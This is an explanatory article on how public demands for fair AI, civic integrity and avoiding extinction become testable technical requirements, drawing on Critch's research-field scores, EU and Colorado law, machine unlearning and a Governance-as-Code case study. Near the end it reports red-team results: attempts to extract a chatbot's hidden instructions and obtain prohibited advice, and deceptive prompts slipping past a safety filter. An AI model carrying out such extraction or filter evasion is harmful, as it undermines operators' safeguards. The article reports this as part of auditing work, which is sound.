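# Turning public demands on AI into technical research: fairness, civic integrity and the avoidance of human extinction

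## What a governance demand is

A governance demand is social or political pressure on the makers and users of artificial intelligence to ensure that the technology produces, or avoids, some effect on society as a whole. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch defined the term this way in a 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI risk. The post scored ten fields of AI research by how much they might help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Critch gave three examples of governance demands: that AI should be fair, that it should not degrade civic integrity (roughly, the soundness of elections and public debate), and that it should not lead to human extinction. Twitter had recently decided to maintain a civic integrity policy, which Critch read as a response to pressure from the company's employees and the society around it.

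Critch distinguishes governance demand from consumer demand. Someone who wants a faster chatbot can satisfy that demand by paying a company that offers one. Pressure for fair hiring software, an example of governance demand, comes largely from people who will never buy the software, such as the applicants it ranks. When a company gives in to such pressure, it provides evidence that the demand can be met, which makes it harder for other companies to refuse. A company that complies may have to contradict competitors who claim that no one can meet the demand.

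### Anticipate, legitimize, fulfill

Critch argues that technical research can help with existential safety mainly by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling" the governance demands of the next 10 to 30 years. Anticipating a demand means working out what publics and governments will want before they ask for it. In 2020 he regarded research on fairness and interpretability (making the reasoning of AI systems something that people can understand) as a response to demands that already existed. His example of preparing for a future demand was computational social choice, which studies algorithms for turning individual preferences into group decisions.

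"Legitimize" is used here in the narrow sense of making it easier to establish common knowledge that a demand is likely to become a legal or professional standard. Common knowledge means that each party knows something and knows that the others know it too. If a regulator privately thinks a rule is workable but every company expects it to fail in committee, there is no common knowledge that the rule is likely to become a standard.

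A research paper can help bring about that state of affairs by making a demand seem feasible. Lawmakers and professional bodies usually pass a rule only if it seems reasonable, which depends partly on whether it seems technologically achievable. Researchers change what seems achievable when they begin publishing solutions ahead of time. Fulfilling the demand then means finishing the methods and applying them, so that working systems have the property demanded. The three verbs do not quite describe a sequence, since the early work of fulfilling a demand also legitimizes it.

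Critch argues for starting research early because it makes demands harder to dismiss. If the algorithms needed to satisfy a demand are ten years of research away, large companies can claim, deliberately or not, that nobody could fulfill it and that it is therefore illegitimate. That claim is harder to sustain when the algorithms are one year away, and harder still once they exist, though Critch concedes that denial remains possible. On this account, a method can matter politically before any company adopts it.

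He adds the condition that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even where exaggeration would make a demand look more legitimate. A demonstration counts only if it would raise confidence when people heard about it widely and truthfully. His reason is that exaggeration erodes the shared understanding of what legitimacy is, which the method relies on. If researchers have sometimes called a solution feasible when they only hoped it was, honest demonstrations also become somewhat less convincing.

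### Who makes demands, and in what form

The civic-integrity demand takes several forms in the European Union. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can identify it as AI-made. The European Commission says the article is meant to address deception and manipulation and foster the integrity of the information ecosystem. The marking duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the law-firm briefing *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* by William Fry (2026).

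Governance demands also take forms that, unlike the statute, are not binding. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts, is closer to a technical standard, and companies may choose whether to sign it. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while companies that take their own approach must be able to show that they satisfy Article 50. Company policy is another form. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* in August that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had set out how it would mark Claude's text.

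Colorado wrote the fairness demand into law in 2024 and replaced that law in 2026. The 2024 AI act would have required employers, among others, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the act compelled speech, and that the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. A federal court stayed enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general. In May the governor signed the replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 and drops the risk-management programs and annual impact assessments in favor of notice and disclosure. The bill summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists a plain-language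 account of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, a right to correct wrong personal data, and a right to request human review. Colorado thus moved from a duty about unfair effects to duties about procedure, which are much easier to check but which a company can meet while its software still treats groups unequally. Existing discrimination law still covers the effects.

Courts can block laws, but they also hear complaints about automated decisions. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, June 2026) reports on a California lawsuit whose plaintiff alleges that Workday's screening software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. No court has yet weighed the allegation. According to the National Law Review, however, California's employment regulations already let agencies consider anti-bias testing, or its absence, when they investigate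 such complaints. A company's test results, or its lack of any, can therefore become evidence in a dispute.

Much of the pressure over extinction has come through open letters. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, until there was broad scientific consensus that development would proceed "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. The letter does not specify which findings would establish the scientific consensus.

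On July 28, 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Zvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI capabilities may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the development of the most capable general-purpose models, and they write that these tools do not exist today. Their request is unusually close to Critch's scheme, because it asks for the feasibility work and leaves any rule for later. They write about losing control but never mention extinction. That September, the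 advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations were blunter in a letter to the US Senate (ARI, 2026). They called the risks of the most advanced systems "plausibly existential" and asked for binding government safety standards with mandatory independent audits.

Legislators have taken up the demand. In a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *‘AI Is A National Emergency’*, Senator Bernie Sanders cited polling in which 81% of Americans said that Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI, though he named no pollster. Companies are both targets of the demand and among those making it. In September 2026 the heads of six technology firms signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary.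 The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on November 30 Amodei went further, asking for the government to have authority to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also said that Anthropic would delay the first main stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks, a company policy that Anthropic could reverse.

### Improving a system and governing it

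Two kinds of research can answer pressures like these. One changes the system, for example through a training method that makes hiring software err equally often for men and women, or one that makes a model refuse to help with a weapon. The other changes what people outside the company can find out or enforce. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, call the second kind technical AI governance and define it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Unlike AI safety research, they write, it does not aim directly at making systems safer.

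Technical work can show governments where they need to intervene, as when progress in video generation gives early warning of convincing deepfakes. It can help officials compare the rules they could adopt. It can also provide the means of enforcement. One example is a robust way to evaluate a model with "black-box" access, where the examiner can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. This method would not make the model less dangerous, but it would let a third party conduct an audit, which examines a system or its developer against stated criteria.

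Marking AI-made text belongs in this category, because a mark helps readers and platforms tell where a story came from but doesn't make a false story any truer. Critch's idea covers both kinds of research. The distinction matters because either kind can succeed without the other. A developer might build a safe model but have no way to convince anyone that it is safe, and a thorough audit might show that a model is unsafe. Reuel and colleagues add that solving every technical problem they list would not solve AI governance, since some of its problems mainly need non-technical solutions.

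### The vocabulary of testing

Before an engineer can test the demand that "AI should be fair", it has to become a requirement, which consists of a property that a system must have, a test for that property and a limit on the result. Engineers usually test a model, a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training on data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote, as in an ordinary program. A product such as a chatbot adds instructions, filters and an interface to a model, so a result for the model alone may not hold for the product.

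An evaluation is any organized attempt to measure what a model does or can do. Testers might send it 500 questions about voting procedures and count the wrong answers. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, which lets people compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's. A threshold is the value at which a result starts to have consequences. It may separate a pass from a fail or trigger a new duty. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, is an early proposal for a threshold that triggers duties. It suggests that whenever a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain research and development, and other developers should be notified.

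A base rate is the share of a group that has the property someone is looking for. A false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that a test flags anyway. Suppose a detector of AI-written posts catches 90% of them and has a false positive rate of 2%. If it checks 10,000 posts, of which 100 are AI-written (a base rate of 1%), it flags 90 of those 100 and 198 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote. Only 90 of the 288 flagged posts, about 31%, are AI-written. If half of the 10,000 posts were AI-written, the same detector would flag 4,500 of them and 100 human-written ones, so 98% of its flags would be right.

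In general, with base rate b, detection rate t and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are correct is

b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f).

The detector and its false positive rate are the same in both cases, but the population is different. A seller who advertises "a 2% false positive rate" has therefore not said how often an accusation will be wrong, which is 69% of the time in the first case. Base rates also differ between groups of people, which matters a great deal for fairness.

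Once a requirement has been stated, there are three possible verdicts on whether present methods satisfy it. *Met* means that a credible test exists and present methods can bring a system within the required limit. *Testable but not met* means that the test exists, but systems fail it or pass only under conditions too narrow for the intended use. *Not yet testable* means that no available test could settle the question. Sometimes this is because nobody has agreed on what to measure. With extinction, a further difficulty is that no one can run the trial and count the failures.

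Each verdict applies to a requirement with a particular test and limit, so a stricter limit can change the verdict from *met* to *not met*. The verdict doesn't automatically apply to the demand behind the requirement, because a test generally measures a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. For example, a company could mark every sentence its model writes while public debate got worse. A researcher who reports success on the proxy as success on the demand breaks Critch's rule against exaggeration, even if every number in the paper is correct.

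## Choosing which demands deserve research

A researcher who accepts Critch's case still has to pick a demand. A method can take ten years to build, and by then companies may have built it themselves or legislators may have lost interest. Critch's post and the replies to it suggest five questions to ask first:

- Will publics or governments make this demand within the 10 to 30 years that Critch had in view?
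- Is it legitimate, in the ordinary sense that meeting it would be just and would do some good?
- Would a working method change what the law can ask for?
- Is the area neglected, so that more research would make a difference?
- Could somebody use the method to do harm?

"Legitimate" here is a separate matter from Critch's "legitimize", since people can come to expect an unjust demand to become a standard.

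### Scores for ten fields

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten research fields out of ten. By existential safety he means preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. He calls the scores "entirely subjective" and warns that he deferred to essentially nobody else's judgment. He rates a field's helpfulness by what the world will probably do with its results, so a field can score badly even if its researchers mean well. He rates neglect by comparing a field's technical progress with the progress he thinks necessary, so a fashionable field can still be neglected. The 2030 column is his forecast.

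| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions answerable for a system's effects | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
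| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimization | Avoiding unintended effects of a task | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training systems that interact | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want, to guide a system | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
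| Out-of-distribution robustness | Staying reliable as conditions change | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Interpretability and accountability tie for the highest score, and both make it easier for outsiders to check on developers. Interpretability would also help developers avoid misjudging their own systems. Critch suspects its most important use may be diplomatic, because rival companies and countries can more easily make agreements about AI if they can see something of each other's systems. On accountability, he compares AI laboratories with drug companies, which need authorization to develop a synthetic virus, must follow standard safety protocols and undergo third-party audits. He wrote that a technology company in 2020 could develop a dangerous algorithm in private under virtually no public rules.

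He values fairness research partly because it makes researchers practice encoding a value that serves a whole society. He also thinks it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say, so he sees the demand for fairness as applying to the risk of extinction too.

Critch scores some research areas lower because of how they could be misused. He gives agent foundations a 3 partly because a very good theory of human decisions could help advertisers control public opinion. Preference learning gets a 1 because he expects companies to use it mainly to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and advertisements. He extends the point to most work on AI alignment, which tries to get a system to do what a person or institution wants. He argues that progress in alignment lets companies release powerful systems sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties about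 them.

Critch admitted that this opinion was unpopular, and several readers of his post disputed it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the assumption that companies release a product as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. He argued that if a company instead releases a product when its reliability and speed add up to some total, better methods for reliability would make the released product more reliable, though somewhat slower. Critch answered that reliability dominates such decisions so strongly that he treats it as the only factor, in which case better methods mostly lead to earlier releases. Neither offered data, and the low marks depend heavily on who is right.

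Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, made what seems the more damaging point. Most governance demands take the form "please make your AI systems satisfy property P", where P is a vague phrase such as "fairness". Shah wrote that researchers meet such a demand by working out which behaviors count as P, training the system toward them and making sure it keeps to them in new situations. The training step draws on preference learning and the last step on robustness, the two fields with the lowest scores. If Shah is right, the scores are a poor guide to which techniques a demand will need, though they can still indicate fairly well where one more researcher would add something the market would not have paid for.

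### The right to erasure: law before method

If feasibility matters as much as Critch thinks, it should be hard to turn a demand into law before anyone has shown how to meet it. The right to erasure tests this prediction. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, lets people ask an organization to delete their personal data in certain cases. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three such cases: the organization no longer needs the data, it processed the data unlawfully, or the person withdraws consent.

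Removing a record from a model trained on it is harder than deleting it from a database, because no single value inside the model holds the record. Machine unlearning is the field that tries to remove the record's influence. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines the goal strictly, as making the model's outputs indistinguishable from those of a model that never learned from the data. Retraining from scratch without the record would achieve this, but it takes a lot of computation.

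Exact unlearning reduces the retraining needed to delete a record. The developer splits the training data into parts in advance and trains a separate component on each, so only the component that used the record has to be retrained. Approximate unlearning estimates how far the record shifted the model's internal values and reverses that shift. According to *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), exact methods remove the data completely, while approximate ones need less computing and storage but leave the removal incomplete.

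*UCD* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method for language models, calls Article 17 of the GDPR a major driver of unlearning research and adds that researchers have since turned to copyrighted and harmful material as well. Some of the research predates the regulation, however. The paper cites work on unlearning by Cao and Yang from 2015, the year before the GDPR was adopted, though most of the other unlearning papers it cites date from 2021 or later.

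Legislators could probably act without a method because they had databases in mind, where the demand was plainly feasible. If so, the case fits Critch's theory better than it first seems to. The right became law because it looked reasonable, and people only later applied it to systems where nobody had a good way to comply. The case also shows law influencing research, which Critch recognized in fairness research but gave less weight than work done in advance.

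Unlearning methods still fall short of the original goal. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tested existing methods on datasets built to contain similar samples and reports that they are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning. *Label Leakage Attacks* reports that unlearning is significantly vulnerable to malicious attack. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warned policymakers against expecting too much. A method that removes information from a model may not stop the model from producing it, or vice versa.

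*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) takes another way out by arguing that the law asks for less than researchers have assumed. Once an organization has anonymized personal data, the paper reasons, the data are no longer personal and the right to be forgotten is satisfied. Its method gives the data to be forgotten a formal privacy guarantee in advance. One version uses probabilistic k-anonymity, under which an attacker has at most a 1-in-k chance of linking a record to the right person. The other uses ε-differential privacy. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results of a procedure M,

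P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.105. A developer can meet this limit and prove it, but whether that counts as erasure is a legal question for the courts.

Enforcement of the right to erasure is uneven even when no AI model is involved. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national privacy regulators, says that erasure is among the GDPR rights people use most and a frequent subject of complaints. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports a 2025 review of how organizations handle deletion requests. According to *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, 32 authorities gathered responses from 764 organizations, and many of these were falling short. An unlearning method that needs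 little compute and has a reliable test would still let a regulator order a developer to remove a person's data from a model and then check the result, but it would do little about organizations that handle ordinary deletion badly.

### Twitter: a demand met, then dropped

Twitter's civic integrity policy, which Critch cited as a response to governance demand, needed no research breakthrough. It set rules for what users could post about elections, and it depended on the company's willingness to enforce them. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. In September 2023, after press reports of cuts to its election integrity team, he posted that the team was gone.

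The platform did not keep enforcing the policy in the same form after it changed owners, although the evidence that a large platform could run such a policy still stood. Once a policy has been shown to be feasible, a company can't credibly call it impractical, but it can still abandon the policy unless a law or a professional standard binds it. This is a reason for researchers to favor demands in areas where a legislature is likely to act, since a method adopted only voluntarily can fall out of use when the management changes.

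### Social choice: a demand expected

Critch rated computational social choice above fairness and considered preparing for future demand for it even more important than answering existing demands. He expects that once developers can build powerful AI that reliably does what one user wants, economic and political pressure will lead them to sell it widely. People and institutions will then act through systems too fast and too complicated for anyone to follow. Society will need algorithms to hold the combined behavior of these systems accountable to human well-being, and people will have to agree on the principles those algorithms apply, which Critch calls the algorithmic social contract. He thinks it would be a terrible idea to let future AI systems work out these principles, because people would then be less able to check whether the answers made sense.

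Christiano doubted that this needs a special field. He wrote that firms and governments could use AI that serves them as organizations, and that systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. The remaining work would be to improve those institutions, and he did not think computer scientists were the best people to do it. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, replied that nobody can know in advance whether AI systems will fail to coordinate in ways that call for new kinds of rules. Critch answered that strengthening everyone's individual agency does not automatically make a society healthier, and may hasten a destructive outcome.

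Engineers have since built parts of what Critch had in mind. In 2021 Twitter began testing the system now called Community Notes, which shows a user-written correction under a post only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. Both methods combine many people's judgments, but the companies adopted them by choice and can drop them.

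The public demand is weaker. The closest example is the Future of Life Institute's letter, which calls for "strong public buy-in" but doesn't specify how to establish it. Social choice researchers study how to answer that kind of question. Critch's forecast covers 10 to 30 years and only six have passed, so his expectation could still prove right or wrong.

### Whether research follows demand

Counts of papers give a rough check on which areas are neglected. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using a language model, they identified 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words that marked high-risk uses. When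 a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with its share, which reduced the totals to 3,578 academic and 1,527 corporate papers.

Words such as "misinformation" and "phishing" appeared in 53 academic papers (about 1.5% of the total) and 8 corporate papers (about 0.5%). Disclosure, a category that included audits and testing standards, accounted for 15 academic papers and 7 corporate ones. The eight risk areas, which included medicine, finance and copyright, together made up 6% of academic papers and 4% of corporate ones. Strauss and colleagues also found that research on ethics and bias had come to receive attention only from academics.

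These figures suggest that public pressure does not reliably lead to research. The public complained loudly about fairness and misinformation throughout the period, yet the companies published little on either. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that sees danger in the model itself and in unlikely catastrophes. They argue that companies hold the best data on how people use their systems and have the least reason to publish what those data reveal about harm. However, a keyword search misses a paper on false voting information if it uses none of the chosen words, and it cannot count work that a company keeps to itself. The data also end before the EU's requirement to mark AI output took effect.

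Critch gave fairness a neglect score of only 3 for 2020. That may have been right for the whole field, but it would be too low for fairness research inside the companies that build the largest models. His judgment that accountability was highly neglected fits better with the small number of papers on auditing.

Governments fund research according to political priorities, which can change faster than a research field can. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced that it was ending grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants on misinformation. That July the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. A researcher who began work on misinformation in 2020, when Critch listed civic integrity among his examples, could have anticipated the demand correctly and still lost an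 American grant five years later.

### Unjust demands and failed rules

The AI researcher Daniel Filan complained that Critch's post seemed to favor existing governance demands as they stand. He argued that many present and likely demands for accountability are unjust and do little for existential safety. One example he gave was regulatory capture, in which established companies gain influence over their regulator and get rules that are lenient for them and strict for newcomers. In other cases, he said, the rules for an activity are written by people who know little about it and have no interest in its proper uses. Critch had also praised the GDPR for giving humanity a bargaining position over how companies use data. Filan objected that the EU is not the same as the people of Europe, so the regulation changes who controls companies, and one still has to ask whether that change is good.

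Filan conceded that letting more people make demands of AI companies is likely to help prevent human extinction, even if it works badly on other issues. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and outsiders may judge the danger of a company's technology with less bias than insiders do.

Critch answered that he favored the GDPR because it had started a process in which governments decide how far systems may reason about people, not merely because it was an existing demand. He said later rules could build on it, for example by forbidding systems to use personal data to deceive or manipulate. He defended fairness by arguing that people fight less when things are fairer. He also agreed with Filan that researchers should legitimize only demands that are in fact legitimate.

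The two men agree on the principle, but Critch's reply defends two particular demands and offers no general test for others. Researchers can still look for signs of capture. Suspicion is reasonable if only the largest developers could afford to meet a proposed requirement and those same developers are lobbying for it. Technical work can sometimes help, because a cheap public test makes it harder to use the cost of compliance to keep newcomers out.

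Another objection is that technical work can settle political questions without anyone noticing. The anonymization argument about the GDPR is a mild example. Engineers proposed a reading of what a person can claim under the law, and their software puts that reading into practice. If developers adopted the software widely, legislators might never debate whether people who ask for erasure should get more than anonymity. Critch saw a related danger in the field he favored and cited an article in which Seth Baum warns against treating social choice methods as a complete answer to the ethics of AI. Researchers can reduce the danger by stating which choices their method leaves open, such as the value of k or ε, and who should make them, though this helps only if someone with authority takes up those choices.

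Rules may also fail to achieve their own aims. In a 2024 law-review essay, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They found that a proposal may not match the harm that prompted it, that regulators may lack the technical or institutional means to carry it out, and that making a rule concrete tends to expose conflicts between the values it serves. Critch's reply to Filan suggests that even an imperfect law helps by giving later legislators something to amend. The right to erasure lends some support to both sides, since it set off a decade of research but many organizations still handle ordinary deletion requests poorly. Guha and colleagues' argument favors research that tests whether a proposed rule could work before a legislature adopts it, including research that finds it could not.

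### Present harms and extinction

Researchers also disagree over whether work on extinction takes attention away from harms that AI is already doing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the claim that it does the distraction argument. Its proponents say that talent, money and attention are finite, and that spending them on unlikely catastrophes postpones justice for the marginalized communities that bear most of the existing harm. Some engineers, in turn, find calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" too vague to change how anyone trains a model. Those who take extinction seriously can add that nobody will be able to correct it afterwards.

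To measure the division, Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Neither subject had crowded out the other at these conferences. Together they made up about 6% of all the papers, which suggests that both compete far more with the rest of AI research than with each other. The balance may differ at companies, given what Strauss and colleagues found about corporate work on bias.

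The study's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers in the set stayed within one camp. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The separation looks real but incomplete, since 51% of these repeat authors had a record that mixed the two subjects. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the camps, with the best-connected 5% of authors lying on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. That figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network rather than from a divide between safety and ethics.

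This suggests choosing methods that serve both kinds of research, though it doesn't show what would happen to one if funders cut the other. Roytburg and Miller point out that interpretability techniques from safety research could support the bias audits that ethics researchers want. They also propose a benchmark that would require a model to resist attempts to get around its safeguards while treating groups fairly. A researcher could take up either project without first deciding which harm matters more.

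## Turning a demand into a testable requirement

When legislators write a governance demand into law, they usually leave its key terms undefined. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to reach "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness and to examine their data for "possible biases". An engineer cannot test a system against either phrase until someone turns it into a specific requirement, which involves choices that the legislature did not make.

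Turning a demand into a testable requirement takes eight steps: name the harm, say who owes the duty, choose an observable property, choose a proxy for it, define the test cases, set the threshold, record the evidence, and state what triggers a new test. Each step involves both technical findings, which further evidence could overturn, and value judgments, on which well-informed people can still disagree. Many companies seem to have no routine for this. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners, and found that organizations often lacked a structured way to carry the Act's duties into their projects. The sample is small, and the interviewees came from the researchers' own network.

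*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns parts of the Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks that software can run before a release and during use. Its main case is a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field. Paul and Nandy class the chatbot as high-risk under the Act's heading for creditworthiness assessment. It answers 12,000 queries a day by retrieving passages from 84,000 documents and passing them to a language model.

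### The harm and the duty

"Possible biases" could refer to several harms. A chatbot might refuse requests from some groups more often, give them worse advice or describe them in insulting terms. Tests can show which of these a system does, but which of them deserves a requirement is a value judgment, and the people who would be harmed may rank them differently from the company. Paul and Nandy chose framing, in which two people ask the same question and one gets more cautious or less definite advice because of who they appear to be.

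The second step is to say who has to prevent the harm. The company that runs a chatbot has often built it on another company's model without seeing that model's training data. Paul and Nandy read the Act as requiring the model's developer to publish a summary of the training content. On their reading, the company that builds on the model may rely on that summary and has to document only what it controls, namely the examples it used to adapt the model and the documents the chatbot retrieves.

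Who controls which data is a question of fact. Who should be responsible for it is a political choice, which the Act has largely made. The chatbot passed the check on the underlying model, but that check confirms only that a summary exists and is machine-readable, so an inaccurate one would also pass. The chatbot failed the check on its own data because a third of the 42,000 expert-written examples the company used to adapt the model came from a contractor with no documented quality process.

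### From "possible biases" to eight text features

An observable property is one that a tester could see hold or fail. Here, the property is that advice should stay the same when only the user's apparent age, income, region or gender changes. Article 10 of the Act covers biases in data, whereas this property concerns answers. Testing answers is sensible because they are what users see, but it is still an interpretation of the law. The property also assumes one definition of fairness, and such definitions can conflict. A 70-year-old who asks about investments may need more cautious advice than a 25-year-old, but this test would count the difference as a failure.

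No software can read "framing" directly off a page, so Paul and Nandy replaced it with eight features that software can compute:

- how positive or negative the recommendation is
- the ratio of words about caution to words about opportunity
- how often the text hedges
- how many direct instructions it gives
- its reading level
- the number of assertions per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words)
- how often it adds a disclaimer or refuses
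- how many explicit figures it offers

Technical research can test whether software measures these features reliably and whether differences in them are associated with worse outcomes for users. Choosing which features to include is partly a judgment about what matters in advice. Paul and Nandy accept that the list will miss some biases. For example, a chatbot could pass the test while giving one group false information in the same tone and with just as many figures.

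The test cases come from counterfactual probing, in which the tester writes a request, makes copies that differ only in the user's implied demographics, and compares the answers. For most features the comparison uses the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers on a feature and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if demographics had no effect.

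If each of the eight tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and if the tests were independent, a chatbot that treated everyone alike would fail at least one of them about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). The Holm correction reduces this to at most 5% by requiring the smallest p-value to fall below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on.

Using 500 queries, Paul and Nandy found that three of the eight features depended on the implied demographics. The dependence was strongest in the balance between caution and opportunity and in the number of direct instructions, with corrected p-values below 0.001. For this chatbot, the requirement is *testable but not met*. The p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not show how large the differences were or whether anybody received worse advice.

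The rule passes a system if no feature shows a statistically significant difference. Small tests rarely detect such differences, so a company that tries 20 queries is more likely to pass than one that tries 5,000. A stricter rule would set a maximum acceptable difference and require enough queries to rule out anything larger.

The choice of test cases can also decide the result. Paul and Nandy's other system writes 3,500 items of marketing copy a day, which pass through a safety filter. The filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs. But when they tried 150 prompts designed to produce claims that were technically true yet deceptive, the filter let through 34% of the misleading claims.

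### Setting the threshold

For robustness, meaning here resistance to attempts to make the system misbehave, Paul and Nandy set the lowest acceptable pass rate by a formula:

threshold = max(floor, claimed baseline − permitted drop)

The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or from an official standard once one exists. The claimed baseline is the level the provider stated in its technical documentation. The permitted drop is how far the system may fall below the claimed baseline.

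Suppose, using invented numbers, that the floor is 85%, the provider claimed 92% and the permitted drop is 3 points. The threshold is the larger of 85% and 89% (92 minus 3), so it is 89%. A system that resists 87% of attacks is above the floor but still fails, because it is more than 3 points below the provider's claim.

The formula holds companies to their claims, but it also gives them a reason to claim less. If the same provider had claimed only 86%, the threshold would have been 85% and the same system would have passed. Only the floor protects users from a company that promises little, so the floor matters most politically.

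Sampling error also matters. If the 87% came from 200 attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 92%, and the true rate could easily be above 89%. With 2,000 attacks, the interval would run from 85.5% to 88.5%, and the failure would be clear. The measured rate and its margin of error are technical findings, but how much failure to accept, and whether the company or the public should bear the risk when the result is uncertain, are value judgments. Paul and Nandy say that they currently base their numbers on expert judgment.

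Their own use of the threshold is hard to follow. They defined it as a minimum pass rate. In 200 attacks on the chatbot, 23% of attempts to extract its hidden instructions and 8% of attempts to obtain prohibited advice succeeded, and they report that both figures "exceeded" the threshold. If the figures mean pass rates of 77% and 92%, the chatbot failed both tests only if the threshold was above 92%.

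A requirement with precise numbers can also be ambiguous. The framework's standard for human review is a sample large enough to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. The chatbot's staff reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, which Paul and Nandy call far too few. If "detect" means a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers would be enough. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points, the staff may need about 370.

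### Evidence and the next test

Each check in the framework records which article of the Act it relates to, along with the floor, the claim, the permitted drop and the source of each. An assessor who thinks a 3-point drop is too generous can then object without having to find the number in a script. What the system did is a technical question, but how much of the record outsiders may see is a choice for companies and lawmakers. The chatbot's operators had kept too few records. Its answers varied at random by design, and nobody logged the setting that controlled the variation, so two people could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, with no record of why.

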